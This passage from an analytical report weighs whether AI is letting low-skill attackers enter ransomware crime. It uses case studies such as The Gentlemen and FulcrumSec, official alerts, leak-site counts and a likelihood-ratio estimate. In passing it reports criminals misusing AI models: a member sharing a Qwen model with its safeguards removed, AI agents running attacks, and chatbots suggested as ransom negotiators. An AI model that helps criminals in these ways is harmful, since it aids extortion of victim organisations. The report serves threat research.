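It is also unclear how much money the analysis brings in. In June 2026 FulcrumSec claimed it had stolen 1.3 terabytes from the drug company Novo Nordisk and used a team of AI agents to study the company's own AI models. It demanded $25 million and did not get it. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Reuters report, adds that the group then considered selling parts of the data and that Reuters could not immediately verify its claims. Uren says that FulcrumSec has sometimes received payment. Most victims of data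 theft refuse to pay, so one refusal is weak evidence. It would be more useful to compare the group's payment rate with that of similar groups that don't use AI.

### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen is the hardest case because it has had by far the greatest effect on the market. By May 2026, only Qilin had named more victims that year. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* (2026) lists AI among three causes of the group's rise, and Check Point Research stresses that a core of about nine people ran the operation. Together they suggest that AI let a small team overtake much larger gangs.

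The group's founder, Hastalamuerte, started with little skill. Krebs on Security (2026) reviewed his forum posts from 2019 and 2020 and found a beginner trying to earn a reputation. In June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, he joined a training course in security-testing tools that lasted several months, and his messages there show him struggling to use them. He then worked with several ransomware services. The Swiss security company PRODAFT believes this work gave him the technical foundation for his own service, according to The Hacker News (2026). Chatbots may have helped him in the last part of this period, but I know of no evidence that they did.

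The launch was quick because he had prepared it while still attacking companies for Qilin. He led ArmCorp, a team of Qilin affiliates, and claimed 14 targets in six weeks. In July 2025, when forum members asked why he had waited 20 days to complain about an unpaid commission, he replied that he had been busy writing his own ransomware. Group-IB found that the first known sample had reached a public malware-scanning site five days before the complaint and already contained the address of the new leak site. The team had also been taking apart other groups' ransomware, including Babuk and LockBit 5.0, to reuse the best parts. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Gentlemen* (2026) likewise attributes the quick launch to an experienced team starting its own operation.

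Besides the 14,700 hacked firewall devices, the new group held 969 tested logins for others. Check Point Research thinks the stock of devices probably predates the group's September 2025 launch, which would explain how it named 38 victims within weeks. The group's administrators give affiliates network access, tools and technical help, so affiliates need less skill and money to get started. AI has no obvious role in either the group's supply of targets or its support for affiliates.

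Affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, compared with the usual 80%. Check Point researchers quoted by Krebs on Security wrote in April 2026 that this offer was drawing experienced operators away from competitors. The closure of RansomHub in April 2025, a few months before this group launched, had also left many affiliates looking for a new service. According to The Hacker News, applicants must hand over at least 1 GB of data stolen from a victim before they can use the affiliate portal. The rule is meant to keep out police and researchers, but it also excludes anyone who has never carried out an attack.

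In May 2026 someone leaked part of the internal chats of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, which show how its members used AI. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages from November 2025 to late April 2026. The administrator, who is probably Hastalamuerte under another name, wrote that he had built a control panel in three days with AI, but that you still need to understand and correct the code. He told affiliates to ask AI about firewall settings instead of asking in the channel, and one message recommends letting GPT and Claude play the negotiator. Members mostly preferred Chinese models, and one shared a version of Qwen with its safeguards removed.

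Analysts disagree about whether the group went further. One member suggested renting computing power to run an open model over hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Check Point Research treats this as an idea the group never carried out, and quotes the member admitting, "I have no idea how to do that". But Ransom-ISAC's timeline lists a rented processor for data analysis in April 2026. Sophos finds it unclear how affiliates used AI, while PRODAFT says the founder "relies heavily" on it to develop and maintain the ransomware and to help after break-ins.

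The leak can't settle this, because it covers only 66 victims, about 16% of those the group had named. It also begins months after the first version of the ransomware appeared, so it can't show whether AI helped write that version.

The figure of nine people is unreliable because it counts accounts in a partial leak, one of which posted only a single message. Group-IB put the membership at about 20. The members still divided the work, so AI does not appear to have replaced the gang's specialists. Some sorted stolen logins, others broke into networks, and teams of two or three shared the proceeds of an attack. The group bought access from brokers and used outside buyers to turn bitcoin into cash. In one negotiation it received $190,000 after asking for $250,000.

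The Gentlemen would probably have risen without AI, given its founder's experience, its stock of network access and its generous terms for affiliates. The best evidence that AI contributed is its small development team. In April 2026 the group fixed its ransomware the same day a decryption tool came out, and AI may help one developer keep up that pace. AI could explain why the group needs few programmers, but not where its affiliates came from.

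The table compares the cases. The offenders who seem to have had the least skill are also the ones with the least confirmed harm.

| Case | Skill before AI | What AI did | Alternative | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ransomware seller | Apparently low | Wrote the ransomware | Leaked code and builders | No named victim |
| Claude Code data thief | Probably experienced | Most steps of the attacks | Affiliates or hired help | Data theft, possibly from 17 or more organisations |
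| FunkSec | Low | Probably helped write the ransomware | Leaked builders | Uncertain, as much of the data was old |
| Black Basta | High | Phishing text and debugging | Its own staff | Large, but little of it due to AI |
| JADEPUFFER | Apparently low | Nearly the whole attack | Brokers and builders for parts of it | Encrypted data, with no way to pay |
| FulcrumSec | Able to break in | Analysed stolen data | Human analysts | Data theft and some payments |
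| The Gentlemen | High | Sped up programming | Hired programmers | Hundreds of named victims |

### The official alerts of autumn 2026

Official warnings cover many more attacks than the case reports do, but in less detail. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the NCSC had seen.

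The NCSC attributes a way of working among attackers to AI, based on attacks it has observed. Its description would fit beginners, whose attacks ordinary precautions should stop, but also experienced gangs attacking more often. Uren describes an AI-driven campaign from June 2026, linked to the INC and Lynx ransomware groups, that harvested logins on a large scale to make up for falling ransom payments.

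Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. AI is suspected in many of the cases, but the count is not evidence of its use, because a company that discovers a breach seldom knows what software the intruder used. Sixteen days is also too short a period to establish a new level, because a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

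On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). States rather than criminals may be behind some of these campaigns. According to Arete, a more specific FBI notice of November 13 lists the methods and technical traces associated with the tool ARTEX so that companies can search their own systems for them. A match would show that an attacker had used ARTEX, but not how skilled the attacker was.

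The timing fits what we expected from the controlled trials, since capable open models had arrived by June and criminals were using ARTEX by August. But all three bodies describe attacks or breaches without counting attackers. The rise would look the same whether 100 established criminals each carried out eight times as many attacks or 700 newcomers joined them and everyone attacked at the old rate.

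### How cases reach the public

Anthropic describes the cases in its 2025 document as "several recent examples" of misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. To appear in either, a criminal had to use Claude, attract the company's attention and do something worth describing. People who asked for malware, got code that didn't work and gave up are unlikely to appear. AI companies never see the criminals who used a leaked malware builder instead of AI.

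Security companies have reason to prefer striking cases because they sell protection, and the first crime of its kind brings them more publicity than another gang using stolen passwords.

Documented cases of AI-assisted crime reveal little about uplift. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 beginners use AI and 20 of them commit a successful crime, while another 1,000 use leaked or rented tools and 15 succeed. The relative uplift is 1.33. If companies report five of the 20 AI-assisted crimes and none of the 15 crimes committed with other tools, the public record contains only the five AI-assisted cases. If 60 people in the second group had succeeded instead, AI would have been much less effective than the other tools, but with the same reporting the public record would be identical.

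Selection can also hide AI's effects, because criminals who run open models privately leave little evidence of using them. AI-assisted crimes therefore almost certainly outnumber the published cases, even if AI made no difference to many of those crimes.

AI companies could reduce the bias in documented cases by drawing a random sample of the accounts they ban for cybercrime and reporting how skilled each user seemed, how far they got and whether the result worked. That sample would include failures but leave out people who never used AI, so incident responders would need to answer the same questions for every attack they investigate, whether or not they find any sign of AI.

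## Reading the ransomware figures of 2024 to 2026

Leak-site counts avoid one bias of published cases, because trackers include a group regardless of the tools its members used. The table lists Check Point's quarterly counts since 2024. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of victims claimed by groups outside the ten largest.

| Quarter | Victims | Active groups | Top-10 share | Victims outside the top ten |
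|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% | 313 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,285 | – | 71% | 663 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,607 | – | 63% | 595 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 56% (later 57%) | 700 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,416 | – | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71.1% | 613 |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | 93 (later 91) | 57.6% | 907 |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% | 1,443 |

Black Kite counts a group as active if it posted in the previous 12 months, and its yearly series is smoother. The figures below come from Black Kite (2026), except for the last column, which subtracts new groups from active ones. Since every new group counts as active, this leaves the older groups that were still posting or had come back.

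| Year to March | Victims | Active groups | New groups | Older groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 2,700 | 61 | – | – |
| 2024 | 4,893 | 79 | – | – |
| 2025 | 6,046 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| 2026 | 7,551 | 127 | 61 | 66 |

Black Kite's count of active groups rose by 31 in the year to March 2026. There were 6 more newcomers than the year before and 25 more older groups. The entry rate, which is newcomers divided by the previous year's count, fell from 70% (55/79) to 64% (61/96). Groups that first appeared in mid-2024 lasted a median of 12.8 months, so many of them were still posting a year later. Faster entry therefore explains little of the growth in the number of names over that year. The count had reached 146 by June, and that later growth may have a different cause.

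### Two reversals in a year

In Check Point's data, the top-10 share fell from 71% to 56% during 2025, climbed back to 71% by early 2026, and then fell to 49% within two quarters. AI improved throughout, and if the length of cyber tasks it can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, that length grew about 2.4-fold between August 2025 and February 2026 and by the same factor again by August 2026. The top-10 share rose 15 points in the first of those half-years and fell 22 points in the second.

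An analyst who inferred AI uplift from market concentration would have concluded from these reports in November 2025 that AI was breaking up the market, in May 2026 that it was helping the big gangs, and in November 2026 that it was breaking up the market after all.

The reversals rule out the idea that AI has steadily dispersed the business since 2022, but not an effect that began in spring 2026, when agents first completed whole practice attacks cheaply. Other slow-moving causes don't explain the reversals either. Ransom payment rates have fallen for six years running, and leaked code has been piling up since 2021. Mass-theft campaigns and closures of large groups are sudden events, so they fit an uneven series better.

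Splitting the market into tiers shows which groups the latest change affected. Qilin was one of the two largest groups in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The other was Akira (by inference) in the first quarter and The Gentlemen in the next two.

| Share of victims | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest groups | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Third to tenth | 46% | 32% | 24% |
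| All other groups | 29% | 42% | 51% |

The leading groups kept their quarter of the market, while the groups just below them lost almost half their share to the rest. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) likewise reports that turnover was greatest below a fairly stable upper tier.

Some of the groups that gained must have been medium-sized, and those are less likely to consist of beginners. Groups outside the top ten averaged 10 victims each in the first quarter and 13.5 in the third. If the 46 additional groups had been beginners with two victims each, and nothing else had changed, the average would have dropped to 6.6. The HHI also fell, from about 640 to between 410 and 530, which raises the effective number of groups from 16 to between 19 and 24. An influx of very small groups would hardly have changed the HHI.

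### What changed from 2025 to mid-2026

The number of ransomware groups reached a record 85 in the third quarter of 2025, but new groups were not appearing faster. Check Point Research counted 14 first-time groups that quarter, against 31 in the previous two quarters together. It attributes the record to affiliates scattering after RansomHub and other services closed, which could raise the number of groups without any new attackers. It is less clear how far the closures explain which groups grew. According to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026), GuidePoint thought that RansomHub's former affiliates probably drove part of Qilin's growth. Black Kite considers the data insufficient to attribute one group's rise to another's fall.

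Leaked code is a weak explanation for the 2025 figures, since the most widely reused ransomware builders had been public for years. AI is no better an explanation, because 2025 chatbots gave little help with whole attacks in the RAND trial.

Attack volume then jumped in the last quarter of 2025. Black Kite's *2026 Ransomware Report* (2026) reports 60% more victims between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the previous six months. Most of that period came before agents could complete the RAND challenges cheaply, so agents can hardly have caused the increase. During those months, Cl0p also posted victims it had stolen from among users of Oracle's business software.

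Concentration returned in early 2026 because a few groups grew quickly. Check Point Research reports that The Gentlemen, LockBit, Nightspire and Play together had 310 more victims than in the previous quarter, while the total for all groups fell by 294. The first two had experienced founders, and Play is a long-established gang. Meanwhile, some rivals declined. Devman's leak sites, for example, went offline after its operator, a former Conti and Black Basta affiliate, appeared on Interpol's wanted list. The number of new group names also rose that quarter, to 21, so entry and concentration increased together.

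Other sources describe a less dramatic quarter. ZeroFox's *Q1 2026 Ransomware Wrap-Up* (2026) reports a 1.5% fall in incidents from the previous quarter, whereas Check Point reports a 12% fall in victims. In Arete's (2026) casework, Akira and Qilin accounted for almost a third of incidents, a smaller share than in late 2025. Arete's figure covers two groups rather than ten, but it does not suggest that the market was consolidating around its leaders.

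*Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives Check Point's account of the second quarter, in which concentration fell because Cl0p's Oracle campaign ended and a broader set of operators filled the gap. If we remove Cl0p's 127 victims from Check Point's first-quarter figures and move the eleventh-largest group into the top 10, the top-10 share is still between 70% and 73%, so Cl0p's departure explains almost none of the drop to 57.6%. Most of the drop came from smaller groups gaining nearly 300 victims, and Cl0p's absence doesn't explain that gain.

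This is the first quarter in which the timing fits an AI explanation. Agents had become capable by April, and the smaller groups grew even though police were acting against services that beginners rely on. Lagonsin lists operations against laundering platforms, exchanges, a service that signed malware to make it look legitimate, and large password-stealing networks. But former affiliates of Devman and other fading groups were also available, and they would have added to the same column of the table.

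### The record quarter

Between July and September 2026, 42 ransomware brands posted for the first time, 2.8 times the average of 15 a quarter in the first nine months of 2025. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.8 to 4.3 if each arrival is independent, and 1.5 to 5.1 if the variance is doubled to allow for bunching. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the increase. Better coverage might explain part of it, since trackers differ a lot in how many newcomers they find. Digitalisation World's *Ransomware surge* reports that Searchlight Cyber, which monitors the dark web, found 73 new groups in 2025, or about 18 a quarter.

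Trackers agree that the third quarter of 2026 set a record but disagree on how sudden the rise was. Check Point's total was 32% above the previous quarter. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a 27% rise, based on figures from Comparitech, a site that reviews security products. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports a rise of only 8.6%, based on figures from Nord Security, which sells VPNs and network security. Nord's totals imply about 2,660 attacks in the second quarter, some 500 more than Check Point counted, so on Nord's figures much of the growth had already happened by the end of June.

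Several oddities inflate the quarter's figures, including DeadLock's batch of apparently old cases. Pogorelec reports that Orova, a group that appeared in July, listed 35 victims in August and two in September. One break-in can also produce many posts. Coker reports that The Gentlemen attacked MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, took a ransom, and later began listing the company's clients as victims too. The named organisations had confirmed 247 (9%) of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted.

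Companies explain the record in different ways:

- **Nord Security** credits the recovery from the takedowns that held down the 2025 figures, the rivalry between Qilin and The Gentlemen, and a move to stealing data without encrypting it.
- **Dragos**, which sells security for industrial equipment, covers only industrial victims. Mooney (2026), in *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*, reports an 11% rise there and points to flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and similar equipment that connect a network to the internet.
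- **Emsisoft**, which sells antivirus software, doubts that AI matters much yet. Connolly (2026), in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, argues that Iran and Russia would have used AI cyberattacks on enemy data centres, instead of drones and missiles, if the attacks worked well.
- **BlackFog**, which sells software to stop data theft, blames AI. BlackFog (2026) attributed the growth of 2025 to large-scale, AI-enabled attacks.

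Coker's article also offers AI as a possible explanation for the record. Of these explanations, only AI and data theft, which Nord mentions, would obviously bring in beginners.

Connolly's argument has little bearing on beginners, who want a small company's money, not to destroy a building as a state at war may. Nord's point about data theft deserves more attention than it has had. A thief who doesn't encrypt anything needs neither ransomware nor an operator to supply it. The shift to theft without encryption lowers the skill that extortion requires, as AI would, and could let people who couldn't have run a traditional attack enter the market and stay.

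A company's explanation seems to reflect what it sells, but not always. Black Kite sells a platform for assessing suppliers' security, and it stresses attacks that arrive through suppliers. In the subtitle of its press release, Black Kite (2026) says AI is lowering the barrier for attackers, but further down it states that AI did not create the year's acceleration. The second statement deserves more weight, because a company that advertises its product as "AI-native" had no commercial reason to make it. Check Point called AI a force multiplier in its *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), but in its quarterly reports it explains the changing number of groups mainly by closures and campaigns. The quarterly explanations deserve more weight because they are based on counts. In *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals,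 credits AI and ransomware services together, which leaves open whether the services alone would have been enough.

The payment data are mixed. Davison reports that the median ransom payment rose 167% in the third quarter, to $400,000, while the average fell 45%, to just over $1 million. If beginners made up a growing share of paid attackers, the median should fall, because they tend to attack small companies and ask for little. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security managers at organisations that ransomware had hit, did find lower median payments. Neither source's payment figures include beginners who never get paid.

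### Weighing the evidence

Likelihood ratios are a way to combine clues that point in different directions. For each observation, we ask how probable it would be if uplift were real and how probable if it were not, and divide one by the other:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if uplift is real) / P(observation if not)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. A ratio above 1 favours uplift, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

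Here "uplift is real" means that about a quarter of the 42 first-time groups (ten or eleven) consist of low-skill attackers who could not have started without AI, and "not real" means that hardly any do, say one. All the probabilities below are illustrative judgements.

| Observation | If real | If not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time groups rose from about 15 a quarter to 42 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
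| The top-10 share fell to 49%, given the extra groups | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Smaller groups averaged more victims than before | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Agents completed whole practice attacks cheaply by spring 2026 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Few beginners on forums were succeeding with AI by July 2026 | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Apparent beginners in published cases did little confirmed harm | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

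Multiplying the six ratios gives 1.05. Someone who thought uplift had a 50% chance of being real before seeing this evidence should now think 51%, and someone who started at 20% should think 21%.

Market concentration gets a likelihood ratio of 1 because AI could raise or lower it, and because the extra groups and the lower top-10 share are largely the same fact measured twice. Tracker reports can be double-counted too. Check Point, Comparitech and Nord all recorded a high third quarter, but they used the same leak sites. An analyst who treated them as three independent confirmations, each with a ratio of 2.5, would arrive at a probability of 87%.

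The result is most sensitive to the first row. If displaced affiliates and data theft without encryption could have produced such a surge 40% of the time, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and the final probability from 51% to 35%. If such a surge would happen only 10% of the time without AI, the ratio rises to 5 and the final probability to 68%. People who disagree about AI uplift probably disagree mostly about how likely the surge was without AI, which can't be estimated from leak-site data.

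### The timing problem

The forum row is also vulnerable because Hughes and colleagues' data stop on July 10, 2026, ten days into the quarter under discussion. The capable open model GLM-5.2 was only a few weeks old then, and the first known criminal use of ARTEX came in August. If most of the uplift arrived after the data stop, forum members would have had nothing to write about yet, and the absence of success stories would be equally likely under both hypotheses. Setting the row's likelihood ratio to 1 raises the final probability from 51% to 63%. Also using the lower ratio of 1.25 for the surge in entry brings it to 46%.

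The official warnings raise a similar problem, because Britain's NCSC dated the marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September, but leak sites were busiest before then. NCC Group, a British security consultancy, counted 749 incidents in May, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity and Rising Hybrid Threat* (2026). Incidents rose 22% in July (NCC Group, 2026) and reached 1,073 in August, according to Palmer's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026). Check Point's monthly count rose from 964 in July to 1,042 in August, then fell to 824 in September, the month from which the NCSC dated the rise.

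Victims appear on leak sites some time after the attack. LockBit usually gives them 30 days before it publishes. If that delay were typical of other groups, July and August posts would reflect attacks in June and July, and most September attacks would appear in October. The record quarter would therefore contain little of the autumn rise.

The summer rise in ransomware posts and the AI-assisted attacks that followed may belong to one wave, with ransomware gangs a couple of months ahead of other attackers. Intelligent CISO's *New ransomware leader emerges as global cyberattacks rise in June 2026* (2026) gives some support for an early start from outside the leak sites, reporting Check Point's finding that cyberattacks of all kinds rose 10% between May and June. The summer rise could also have been a separate burst, produced by old cases, client listings and a contest between the two leading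 gangs, that was subsiding when the AI-assisted attacks began. September's 824 posts were still 17% above the monthly average for early 2026, but that difference is too small to show which explanation is right.

### What the next quarters could settle

The first figure to check is the number of first-time groups each quarter. If the underlying rate fell back to 15, the chance of seeing 30 or more in a quarter would be less than 0.1%. If it stayed at 42, the chance of seeing fewer than 30 would be about 2%. A count above 30 in both the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be hard to dismiss as a temporary burst, unless another large group collapses and its affiliates scatter.

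How long new brands survive helps in interpreting a high count. If the 42 brands disappear at the rate Black Kite found for 2025's newcomers, which had a median life of 4.9 months, about 18 should still be posting in February 2027. If many new brands keep appearing and soon disappear, that would be consistent with beginners running them. If most of the 42 survive and grow, their operators were probably experienced from the start.

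Prices of network access could distinguish the effects of AI from those of police action. In Coker (2026), *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI predicts that tools like ARTEX will devalue the access that brokers sell, and that brokers will switch to selling deeper control of a network. The police operations against password-stealing malware should make access scarcer and more expensive, so a fall in prices would be evidence of an AI effect. McArdle also expects more groups in 2027 and expects large gangs to take over small ones. If he is right, the top-10 share could rise again while AI uplift continues.

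Researchers can test the rise without waiting for the companies' reports. Ransomware.live, a public tracker run by the security researcher Julien Mousqueton, lists victims by day and group, so anyone can remove batches like DeadLock's, shift the dates by a month, and see whether the rise remains. Extending the forum study past July would also show whether beginners stopped complaining about AI and began reporting results with it.

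Arrests can reveal who was behind a ransomware brand, and seized computers can show what a suspect asked an AI model to do. In autumn 2026, Spanish and German police dismantled KillSec and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected of being an operator. The suspect's age doesn't prove low skill, and KillSec was already active in 2025.

A few investigations would be the most informative step. Suppose incident responders examined attacks by eight of the 42 new groups, chosen at random, and judged whether the attackers were beginners who depended on AI. The chance of finding none among the eight is about 10% if a quarter of the 42 groups fit that description, and 85% if only 2% do. Finding none would lower the probability of uplift from 51% to about 11%, and finding two would raise it to about 97%. The sample would have to include groups that attack small companies, which rarely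 hire responders, so someone else would probably have to pay for the investigations.
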